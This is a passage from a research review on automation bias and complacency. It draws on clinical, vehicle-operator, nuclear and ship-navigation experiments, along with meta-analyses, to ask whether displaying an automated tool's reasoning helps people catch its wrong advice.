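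A dial's last reading helps predict its present one, because pressure and temperature take time to change. Recommendations are different, since a doctor can learn almost nothing from yesterday's panel about whether today's patient has an old kidney result. If such errors occur at random, a doctor who reads one panel in 20 will see about one in 20 of them. Occasional checking works much better against a persistent fault. If the software started to misread every patient's weight, the same doctor would probably come across the fault within a few dozen doses.

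### When checking less is reasonable

If a check sometimes takes more effort than it's worth, people who skip it aren't necessarily doing anything wrong. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection to research on complacency in 2000. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, they complain that calling an operator complacent means blaming the operator for missing a signal. Even an ideal observer, who checks several instruments at the best possible rate, will sometimes miss a signal on one while looking at another. They argued that researchers should first work out the best rate and call people complacent only if they check less often than that.

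*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to determine whether people became complacent in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. Its model rates how efficiently people divide their attention. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But their monitoring improved over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse, so they may have been learning the job.

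In this model, the best sampling strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, but in the dosing example, a lower error rate justifies less checking. Whether someone counts as complacent therefore depends on the losses and probabilities the researcher uses in the calculation.

The most important input for the doctor is the tool's real error rate, and years of use may give a poor estimate of it. The table uses the number of correct doses, but a doctor who no longer reads the panel can only count doses that caused no obvious trouble. If a patient bleeds a week later, the doctor may blame the disease. Suppose the tool errs once in a thousand doses. A doctor who has accepted 9,998 doses without reading the panel has probably accepted about ten wrong ones. If none came to light, the doctor will estimate the error rate at one in 10,000 and see no point in checking, even though at the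 real rate a check is worth almost ten times the effort it takes.

In the example, a doctor who cuts back after years of careful checks that found almost nothing has good evidence for doing so. It would be complacent to stop checking early and then treat the lack of noticed errors as proof that the tool is reliable. Both kinds of doctor may behave identically on any given day, and a single missed error isn't enough to distinguish them. It also matters whether the doctor considers the patient's risk as well as their own time, since reading the panel takes 15 seconds of the doctor's day but the patient suffers the overdose. Even a doctor who is right to skip most panels should read one when something is different, for example when the patient has been vomiting all week.

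The value of reading the panel also depends on how many wrong doses it exposes. If it exposed only 5% of them, at an error rate of one in a thousand, reading it would be worth only 9 seconds of the doctor's time, and the doctor would be right to ignore it. A hospital whose staff ignore a display should consider whether the display is useful before blaming them.

### Looking without noticing

People can also look at the right information and still miss what is wrong with it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, most of them received a diagnosis from an automated aid, while a control group worked without one. The instrument readings needed to verify a diagnosis were hidden, and clicking on one revealed it for ten seconds.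 For most faults, two to four readings were enough to verify the diagnosis.

As the students gained experience, they opened fewer of the useful but unnecessary readings and still opened more than 90% of the necessary ones, which Manzey and colleagues regard as efficient. The main exception was the most complex faults, where a full check also required intervening in the system and seeing how it reacted. Students with the most automated aid, which carried out the repair procedure for them, often skipped that step.

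Then the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, and up to half of the students followed it. Of the 18 who did, seven had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 11 had opened all of them, and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis.

Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on each reading once the numbers didn't fit, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had on correct diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues think that the students who missed it were still going through the checks they had learned, but no longer took in what they saw.

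They didn't consider this conclusive, so they ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked what the student had looked at and what it showed. They concluded that people follow wrong advice in three ways: they check incompletely, they notice a contradiction but trust the aid anyway, or they look at the contradictory information without registering it.

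A hospital that requires doctors to open the panel before prescribing could therefore record every panel as opened while its doctors check very little. An always-on display is even harder to assess because there is no click to record. The students had also used the aid for hours rather than years, so they had much less time than the doctor to form a habit.

In the second experiment, the aid's failures affected the students more strongly than its successes did. Manzey and colleagues had expected this, because people who skip a check without harm become more likely to skip the next one, while a single visible failure can reverse the process. Errors that nobody notices don't have this effect. They also cite earlier experiments with the same kind of aid, in which people who had never seen it fail, for instance in training, checked its advice less. If the doctor had met a few deliberately wrong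 doses during training, the habit of reading the panel might have lasted longer.

Long use of a tool may weaken people's ability to check it as well as their inclination to do so. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose hospitals introduced software that points out possible growths in the bowel. In the three months before the software arrived, they found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of those they did without it. The study only compared two periods, so a change in the patients could explain the drop. If the effect is real, a doctor who hasn't worked out a dose for six years may read the panel and still miss a wrong dose.

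### Experts with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and classify each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram was shown with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. To build trust in the system, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

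| Radiologists | Classified correctly when the suggestion was right | Classified correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misread most of the mammograms. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was.

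The figures probably exaggerate what happens in a hospital. As Sánchez points out, 12 errors in 40 is a far higher rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Dratsch and colleagues also acknowledged, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, that nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. Some of the 12 may have been hard images that radiologists would have misclassified anyway. No group skipped the ten correct suggestions either, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the trust those suggestions built. It does show that specialists often accept wrong advice about images they can examine for themselves.

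Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that it might help to show users the probability of each output, teach them how the system reasons, or make them feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment tested none of these measures.

A smaller study included the unaided comparison that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. According to Sánchez, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that they looked at these cancers less often and for less time when using the AI. They apparently took the absence of a prompt to mean that they didn't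 need to look at an area. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may differ in size in routine screening. Reasoning attached to the prompts couldn't have prevented these omission errors, because the cancers the AI missed had no prompts.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied time pressure, which is common in hospital laboratories. In the study, 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they estimated again with help from a working AI model that was accurate on about half of the images. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images.

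The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI moved an expert's estimate across 25%, the level of tumour cells that one type of DNA test requires. In 29 cases it moved the estimate from the wrong side to the correct one, and in 38 it did the opposite. They report those 38 cases, out of 560 assisted estimates, as an automation bias rate of 7%.

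The 560 estimates behind that rate include those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with, so this kind of error couldn't occur. The rate must have been higher among the cases where it could. But the AI may not have caused all of these errors. Nobody repeated the task without it, and an expert who estimates 24% one week and 26% two weeks later may just be inconsistent.

Time pressure didn't make these harmful switches more common, with 19 in each condition, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues didn't test this difference statistically because there were so few cases. Across all images, they found a modest but statistically significant increase in how far the experts moved towards the AI's figure under time pressure. Most pathologists experience a shortage of time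 as a long queue of specimens, which is unlike a ten-second countdown.

The interface showed some of the AI's reasoning by marking the cells that the model had detected and displaying example images to explain its prediction. No group worked without these explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they reduced the errors or added to them. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that the example images may have increased trust in the AI and therefore reliance on it.

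### Whether displayed reasoning helps when advice is reliable

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) tested whether showing reasoning offsets the effects of reliability by varying both. Participants in a simulated task chose the best uncrewed vehicle for a mission, with advice from an automated system called the Recommender. It was right 65% of the time for some participants and 90% for others. Within each group, some saw a moderately transparent display and others a highly transparent one.

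Higher transparency made people faster and more accurate, and they reported lower workload. It also stopped users of the 65% adviser from rejecting more of its correct advice. But people with the 90% adviser accepted more of its wrong advice, even with higher transparency.

This is a problem for the claim that a familiar tool needs the same display as a new one. Displayed reasoning helped wary users recognise good advice, but the doctor has used a reliable tool for six years and isn't wary of it, so this benefit should be small. The main remaining reason to show the panel is to expose the rare error, but Gegoff and colleagues found no improvement there. They suggest that people monitor and verify a highly reliable adviser less. If so, the people who needed the extra reasoning may not have read much of it.

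Only one in ten of the 90% adviser's recommendations was wrong, so the experiment measured its users' misuse less precisely than their disuse and could have missed a small improvement. The experiment also compared two levels of transparency without testing a display that had none, so it doesn't show that hospitals could safely remove the panel. Reliability also differs from familiarity, and the participants had not used the Recommender for years. Its error rate of one in ten is also much worse than the dosing tool's. People would presumably check a more reliable and familiar tool even less, but this experiment didn't test that.

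The findings give a hospital little reason to rely on a panel as its safeguard against a trusted tool's errors. They are a weaker argument for removing the panel, because the display made people faster and more accurate overall, and a doctor who becomes suspicious of the tool needs something to check.

### When a trusted tool changes

Checking a familiar tool less often makes sense only if its past record applies to the next case. A supplier can replace the software overnight. A hospital can open a kidney clinic and start using the tool on much sicker patients than before. A laboratory can change the units in which it reports a test, or a data connection can fail and leave the tool using old results. In each case the recommendations may look the same, but the doctor's confidence is based on conditions that no longer hold.

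Staff may not notice even when a tool performs very badly. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which was meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently, and they used it routinely without recognising how poor it was. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

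The test didn't track the model's performance over time, so it doesn't prove that the model got worse. But if staff could overlook the fact that a tool missed two cases in three, they would probably also overlook a good tool's gradual decline. Sánchez attributes this to clinicians seeing alerts one patient at a time, which doesn't let them judge how well a model performs across a population. They may remember the false alarms, but a missed case looks like any other patient whose condition suddenly worsened.

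Displayed reasoning can reveal some of these changes. A panel that includes the date of the kidney test lets readers spot a broken data connection, and it could also show the software version. A new mix of patients is much harder to spot, because every input on the panel may be correct and the rule may look as sensible as before. To detect it, the hospital or the supplier has to compare many recommendations with what later happened to the patients. The hospital can also tell doctors when the software changes. After a major update, the doctor's situation is closer to the top of the table than the bottom, and reading the panel is worth 15 seconds again.

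## What experiments with vehicle, plant and ship operators found

Gegoff and colleagues studied reliability using a task in which people choose an uncrewed vehicle for a mission. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments on versions of this task. For example, they shortened the time limit in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* and let people choose how much reasoning to see in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. The task is much simpler than hospital work, but the experimenters decide exactly when the advice is wrong and why, so they can count how often people catch the errors.

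### One mission

The participant sees an aerial map with a search area and two vehicles, which may be drones, ground vehicles or boats. Each vehicle has three scores: how long it will take to arrive, how easily others could spot it and how much fuel it will burn. Lower is better on all three. A separate window shows how much each score matters for this mission, for instance 80% for time and 10% for each of the others. Yellow symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain. If a condition lies on a vehicle's path, it raises or lowers one of that vehicle's scores by a stated amount. Otherwise it has no effect.

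The automated adviser, called the Recommender, proposes one vehicle as Plan A, with the other as Plan B. The participant has 25 seconds to pick one, and then learns whether the Recommender's proposal and their own choice were right.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that time counts for 80%, the drone needs 20 minutes and the ground vehicle needs 24. Rain on the drone's path adds 8 minutes, which makes the ground vehicle the better choice. The Recommender doesn't account for the rain and proposes the drone.

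On the low-transparency display, a table shows only how much weight the Recommender gave to each score. To catch the error, the participant has to notice the rain on the map and calculate the score. On the high-transparency display, the table also shows which vehicle the Recommender considered better on each score, and bar charts show how it calculated the scores. Each condition it took into account appears as a symbol above the bar, with the amount added or subtracted. In this example, the drone's bar would read 20, with no rain symbol above it and a green outline marking it as the better vehicle. The participant would have to compare the chart with the map to notice that the rain symbol is missing, which is the only sign of the error.

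### More good advice accepted, no more errors caught

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) gave this task to 131 students. Each student completed 200 missions, 100 with each display, and some started with the fuller one. The Recommender was right 75% of the time, and the students knew from their training that it was only "reasonably reliable".

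| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (hit rate) | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct rejection rate) | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time taken for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Rated workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one in correct rejections. The students also rated the fuller display as more trustworthy and easier to use.

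In 100 missions, then, the fuller reasoning led a student to accept about four more of the 75 correct recommendations. The student caught about 18 of the 25 wrong ones with either display. Panel A in the hospital example shows the same pattern, including the more negative c.

Here, showing the reasoning made people faster by only a second and reduced their workload by only about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. These results still count against the common objection that showing reasoning slows people down and tires them.

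Before the missions with advice, the students did 20 practice missions without it. They chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time and took about 14 seconds. With the Recommender and the low-transparency display, their accuracy was again about 83%, calculated from the rates in the table, so the advice saved time without making them more accurate. With the fuller display, they reached about 87%. The comparison is rough because the practice came first and the students presumably improved with experience.

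One possible reason the fuller display didn't help the students catch errors is that it contained no new facts about the mission. The vehicles' scores and the weather were on the screen in both conditions, so a student could always check the advice. The charts made the Recommender's assessment quicker to see, and someone who reads them only for that will agree sooner. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that people don't always process the extra information well enough to test the advice against it.

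In 10% of the missions where the Recommender's advice was right, it had overlooked or miscalculated something that made no difference to the answer. The experimenters included these missions so that students couldn't simply reject the advice whenever they saw a mistake. Similarly, a doctor who sees that a recommendation relies on a three-day-old kidney result has to judge whether a newer result would change it.

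The students' task was easier than the doctor's in two ways. They learned after every mission whether the advice had been right, and the advice was wrong often enough to keep them on their guard.

Telling people to check more carefully doesn't seem to be enough either. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* describes a later version in which the system told some participants, whenever their trust was inappropriate, to take their time and check the display. The fuller display again improved accuracy, but these messages didn't.

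In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), people did some missions with a recommendation and supporting information, and others with only the supporting information, which was sometimes wrong. They were worse at telling accurate information from inaccurate when they had a recommendation, and the researchers infer that they scrutinised the information less. However, without a recommendation they chose the right vehicle less often and took longer. Extra information improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it.

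### What the system's confidence adds

For 67 of the 131 students, Tatasciore and colleagues added a label showing whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The students learned in training that these meant it was 90% and 60% likely to be right, and the labels were accurate. In each block of 100 missions, the Recommender was highly confident in 50 and right in 45 of those. It was somewhat confident in the other 50 and right in 30.

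A label like this ought to be useful, since it tells people where to look for errors. But the students who had it did no better than the 64 who didn't, on any measure. They hadn't ignored it:

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Time taken for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

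When the Recommender was less confident, the students were slower and readier to disagree with it, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, the confidence label moved their threshold for disagreeing, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell good advice from bad, was about the same for both labels. The gains on one kind of mission cancelled the losses on the other. The 64% is less certain than the other figures because each student saw only five wrong high-confidence recommendations per block.

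Tatasciore and colleagues had also expected the confidence label to help more when the display showed more of the reasoning, because a warning of low confidence might prompt people to study it. But the label had the same effect on accuracy with both displays.

An earlier experiment with pilots had a better result. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter reported in 2006 that pilots deciding how to respond to ice on the aircraft followed wrong advice less often when they could see the system's current confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability. The results may differ because low-confidence advice in the pilot experiment was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting it, and some reported doing so. With the Recommender, the same habit would have meant rejecting advice that was right 60% of the time.

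The lower rejection rate when the tool is confident is worrying for the hospital. A dosing tool that computes its confidence from an old kidney result will report high confidence in the overdose. Tatasciore and colleagues warn about this kind of case, in which the automation lacks information and doesn't detect that it is missing.

### Where the vehicle experiments disagree

Two older experiments give more support to the idea that seeing the reasoning helps people catch errors. Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016) and Kimberly Stowers and colleagues (2020) had people defend a military base with uncrewed land, air and sea vehicles. Participants had to choose the best of the plans that a software agent proposed. The displays in such experiments follow the three levels of the Army laboratory's transparency model.

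Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed both experiments along with 15 others. They report that people with fuller displays accepted more of the right plans and rejected more of the wrong ones. Neither experiment found a change in workload, but people took longer to respond in one of them.

In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, the fuller display raised the hit rate from 88% to 94% but had no overall effect on correct rejections, the same pattern that Tatasciore and colleagues found.

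A 2021 experiment by Adella Bhaskara and colleagues, which also used a Recommender, had the most worrying result by one account. Tatasciore and colleagues, who include one of the experiment's authors, say that fuller reasoning led people to reject less of the wrong advice and made them worse at telling it from right advice. But Van de Merwe and colleagues list the same experiment as evidence that transparency makes decisions more accurate.

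A little arithmetic shows how far "accuracy" can hide a loss of this kind. Take 200 recommendations, of which 150 are right, and suppose that a new display has these effects:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80% (120 of 150) | 90% (135 of 150) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 70% (35 of 50) | 50% (25 of 50) |
| Correct decisions | 155 | 160 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.37 | 1.28 |

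The new display makes people more accurate because they accept more of both right and wrong advice, and right advice is three times as common. They also accept ten more pieces of wrong advice. These figures are invented and may not explain the disagreement about Bhaskara's experiment, since van de Merwe and colleagues seem to credit it with better rejection of wrong proposals too. But a reader who sees only that "accuracy improved" can't rule out that people also accepted more wrong advice.

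In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) studied checking directly by letting participants verify the aid's advice with a calculator, for a small penalty each time. The experimenters also varied the money at stake. When more was at stake, people used the calculator more, rejected more wrong advice and reported a higher workload. This is encouraging for hospitals because it suggests that people respond to risk.

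Fuller reasoning didn't make decisions more accurate, but people used the calculator less and no longer spent extra time on the high-stakes decisions. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit, since people reached equally good decisions with less effort. Someone who wants displayed reasoning as a safeguard might see it less favourably, because the calculator gave an independent answer, while the reasoning came from the same aid that might be wrong. If people rely on that reasoning instead of an independent check, they can catch the aid's errors only when those errors are visible in the reasoning.

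Professionals may also check a system's suggestions less when the system is more transparent. In an experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues describe, airline pilots working as ground operators had to land aircraft that couldn't reach their destination. An automated planner suggested other airports, and the pilots verified its plans less when it was more transparent.

### Reasons that make people more or less complacent

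Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory tested complacency in a different task. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), people supervised a convoy of three vehicles while watching for targets. They rerouted the convoy when necessary, with suggestions from a software agent called RoboLeader. The researchers measured complacency by counting how many of RoboLeader's wrong suggestions each person accepted.

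In the first experiment, participants had information only about the convoy's current route. They became less complacent when RoboLeader gave its reason for suggesting a change, which is good evidence that a reason can work as a safeguard against complacency. But when a further detail made the message ambiguous, complacency rose again and participants chose worse routes.

The ambiguous detail was the age of the report, as in the convoy message about fog that Bhaskara quotes. This seems to count against the argument about the dosing panel, where only the date on the kidney result could save the patient. The two cases may differ in what the reader can do with a date. Someone who learns that a report of fog is an hour old can't find out whether the fog is still there, but a doctor knows roughly how fast kidney function can change in a sick patient and can order another test. A panel might help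 further by marking the result as too old to rely on, so that the doctor doesn't have to work this out each time.

In the second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. RoboLeader's reasons now had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Perhaps participants needed the agent's reasons less because they could judge the suggestion for themselves.

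The vehicle experiments may disagree for a similar reason. In the Australian task, the map already showed everything people needed to find the right answer, and a fuller account of the Recommender's calculation didn't help them catch errors. In the first convoy experiment, the agent's reason included information people couldn't otherwise see, and it did help. Showing the reasoning may therefore expose errors when it gives users facts about the case that they lack, and be less useful when it only describes what the tool did with facts they already have. The experiments weren't designed to test this idea, and they differ in many other ways. If it is right, showing the date of the kidney test on the panel is more useful than showing the formula, because the doctor would otherwise have to open the laboratory record to find the date.

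More detail isn't reliably better. In a 2017 review of the defence research for the Australian government, Bhaskara noted that the highest level of transparency didn't always produce the best outcome.

### Nuclear crews

Most of these participants were students who had learned the task that morning. By contrast, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator.

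Their first two experiments were about the small automatic devices found throughout such a plant, including controllers that hold a level steady and interlocks that prevent unsafe combinations of actions. On a conventional display, operators often have to infer what these devices are doing. The transparent version showed their activity next to the relevant pump or valve, and the crews also had separate displays for studying individual controllers. The second experiment added spoken messages.

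The crews with the transparent displays responded faster when something went wrong, noticed more deviations, completed more of their goals and found the work less complex. They rated their own situation awareness higher only in the second experiment, and only when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

In the third experiment, automation ran the plant's startup procedures while the crew monitored it and stepped in when it stopped. New screens listed what the automation had done, was doing and would do next. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that the screens did not improve situation awareness, workload or goal achievement. Crews with the screens noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked less of its information.

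Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews couldn't watch the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant. An anaesthetist faces the same danger when a panel about the tool competes with the patient's monitors for attention. The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the placement of the information, though, so it doesn't show which change caused the harm. The same information might have helped if it had been shown beside the pumps and valves.

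These crews were also supervising machines that acted, rather than accepting or rejecting advice, so the results are more useful for deciding where to put information than for understanding how it affects trust in a recommendation.

### Ship navigators

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues showed 34 ship navigators the display of an automatic system that avoids collisions and groundings. The display presented 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, with four different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

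When the display showed more information, the navigators understood the situation better and did not report a higher mental workload. Heavy traffic normally makes it harder to follow why the system has chosen a manoeuvre, and the fuller displays removed this added difficulty. But the navigators took longer to grasp what the system had decided and planned when the screen showed its reasoning.

The students in the vehicle task became faster when shown more reasoning, while the navigators became slower. The students had to choose between two plans and could stop reading as soon as one looked better, whereas the navigators had to understand a display that now contained more information. Part of the students' gain in speed may therefore have come from reading less closely than the navigators did. A delay of a second or two matters little to a doctor setting a dose, but it might matter on a ship's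 bridge minutes from a collision. The researchers advise caution about extending the principle to urgent work.

Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies with experts in realistic simulators have generally favoured transparency, but that these experts were often supervising automation rather than judging individual pieces of advice. Of the six experiments in van de Merwe's review in which people responded to proposals, the review identifies only one, with airline pilots, as having used professionals. There is therefore little evidence in this field, and more in medicine, on how experienced people handle wrong advice that comes with an explanation.

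### Why the reviews reach different conclusions

Three attempts to combine this research have produced three different answers.

| | Van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) | Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) | Rajabiyazdi (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 17 | 81 | 46 eligible, 10 in the main calculation |
| Method | Noted whether each outcome rose, fell or stayed the same | Averaged the size of the effects | Averaged the size of the effects |
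| Conclusion | Promising for situation awareness and performance, without added workload | Large reduction in errors | No conclusion that performance improves on average |

Robert Sargent, Brett Walters and Christopher Wickens reported the most favourable figures (summarised in Short, 2026, *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*). Transparency reduced the error rate by 0.99 standard deviations. It also increased trust by 0.81 standard deviations and dependence on the automation by 0.45. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.8 large.

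The gain was smaller when the automation failed, which is when operators most needed it. Errors fell by 0.44 during failures, compared with 1.02 in routine work. Dependence on the automation rose by 0.92 during failures and by 0.22 in routine work. It seems odd that people could depend so much more on failing automation and still make fewer errors, but the averages for errors and dependence may come from different sets of experiments, in which case they don't describe the same people.

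Rajabiyazdi combined ten experiments in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and couldn't conclude that transparency improves performance on average in experiments like these. In a talk on the work, she went further and said there was little evidence that transparency is a principle that holds across systems.

Much of the disagreement comes from which experiments each review included. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments in safety-critical fields published between 2000 and the start of 2021. They found 1,714 records and kept 17 after removing duplicates and applying their criteria. Rajabiyazdi accepted only randomised experiments that fitted one of three planned comparisons. Each of the ten experiments in her main calculation compared two displays, one of which gave exactly one more type of information about the automation. The fuller display tested by Tatasciore and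 colleagues added several types at once, so an experiment like theirs would belong to a different comparison.

The reviewers also defined transparency differently. By Short's account, Sargent and colleagues included explanations of how a system works, statements of its confidence and the raw data behind its output. Short's own experiments, in which people decided whether to close a school because of snow, treated raw forecasting data as transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues separated confidence from reasoning and found that only the reasoning helped. A review that averages results for the two therefore doesn't show the effect of either. Rajabiyazdi raised this problem in her talk, asking whether researchers were comparing "apples to bananas".

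A review's conclusion also depends on which outcome it measures. A reviewer would count the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues as a success if judging by accuracy, but would record no effect if judging by rejection of wrong advice. Reviews of "task performance" also combine such decisions with measures like the time a nuclear crew takes to respond to a fault. None of the three headline conclusions shows whether people accept less wrong advice when the reasoning is displayed.

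Finally, the reviews differ in what their methods can establish. Noting only whether each outcome rose or fell gives an experiment with 10 participants the same weight as one with 176, the range of sample sizes in van de Merwe's review. Averaging the effects avoids this problem but has another, which can be illustrated with invented numbers.

Suppose that transparency improves performance by 0.4 standard deviations on average, but that its true effect varies from display to display with a standard deviation of 0.6. Suppose also that chance adds a variance of 0.08 to each experiment's result. The standard error of the average over k experiments is then:

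√((0.6² + 0.08) / k)

With ten experiments, the standard error is about 0.21, so an observed average of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.81. A careful researcher would say that no average benefit has emerged. With 81 experiments, the interval is 0.26 to 0.54, and the benefit looks well established. The same underlying effect can lead to either conclusion, so the ten experiments don't show that transparency is useless.

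The larger review has the clearer average, but a hospital about to install a panel needs to know how that panel will affect its staff's performance. Under the same assumptions, 95% of new displays would have a true effect between about −0.8 and 1.6, and one in four would make performance worse. Combining more experiments wouldn't narrow that range much, because it reflects real differences between displays. Rajabiyazdi has not yet checked her studies for quality or for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results, which could make the published average higher than the true one. The hospital would learn more from trying the panel on its own staff, with some wrong doses among the right ones, than from any of the three averages.

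## What experiments with clinicians found

Medical studies have tested working professionals on decisions similar to those they make at work, unlike most of the vehicle experiments. In the most useful of these experiments, some clinicians see a recommendation alone, others see it with an explanation, and some of the recommendations are wrong. If explanations protect people from bad advice, clinicians who see explanations should lose less accuracy when the advice is wrong. Many trials only compare clinicians with and without AI, so they can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

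### Heat maps and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

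The clinicians assessed two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. In six more, they also saw an AI model's assessment. The model was reasonably accurate for three of these, and for the other three the researchers used models they had deliberately trained to be biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

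About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an explanation, a heat map on the X-ray showing which areas had influenced the model. The biased models' maps highlighted things unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a trade magazine, that her team considered the fault obvious and expected clinicians to notice it.

| | Change in accuracy without a heat map | Change in accuracy with a heat map |
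|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points (95% CI 0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost with the biased models, an effect not statistically distinguishable from zero. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps could have done slight harm or made up nearly two-thirds of the loss. The experiment rules out full protection, but not a useful partial effect.

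The heat map added about 1.5 points with the accurate model and 2.3 with the biased ones, though both figures are uncertain. These results show no sign of the imbalance in the vehicle experiments, where reasoning mostly helped people only when the advice was right.

According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss without explanations was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. That means the biased models mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients didn't have.

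A heat map is hard to interpret. A clinician who sees a bright patch over bone has to know that the patch marks what influenced the model, realise that bone density is no evidence of pneumonia, and decide to disregard the model's assessment. Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians who make treatment decisions, and acknowledged that other clinicians might have understood the maps better. The date on a kidney test needs much less interpretation, so the failure of heat maps doesn't show that the dosing panel would fail too.

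Another imaging experiment found that even specialists benefited little from a map of the areas that influenced the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review from 2026, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans unaided, then with the prediction, then with both the prediction and the map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the map was added, but the second increase was not significant. The neurosurgeons always worked in this order, so practice may also have contributed to the gains.

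### Four explanations for an antidepressant

A heat map is only one kind of explanation, and perhaps a poor one. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) compared several kinds of written explanation. The researchers recruited 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician made five choices alone and 12 with a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made one in three wrong.

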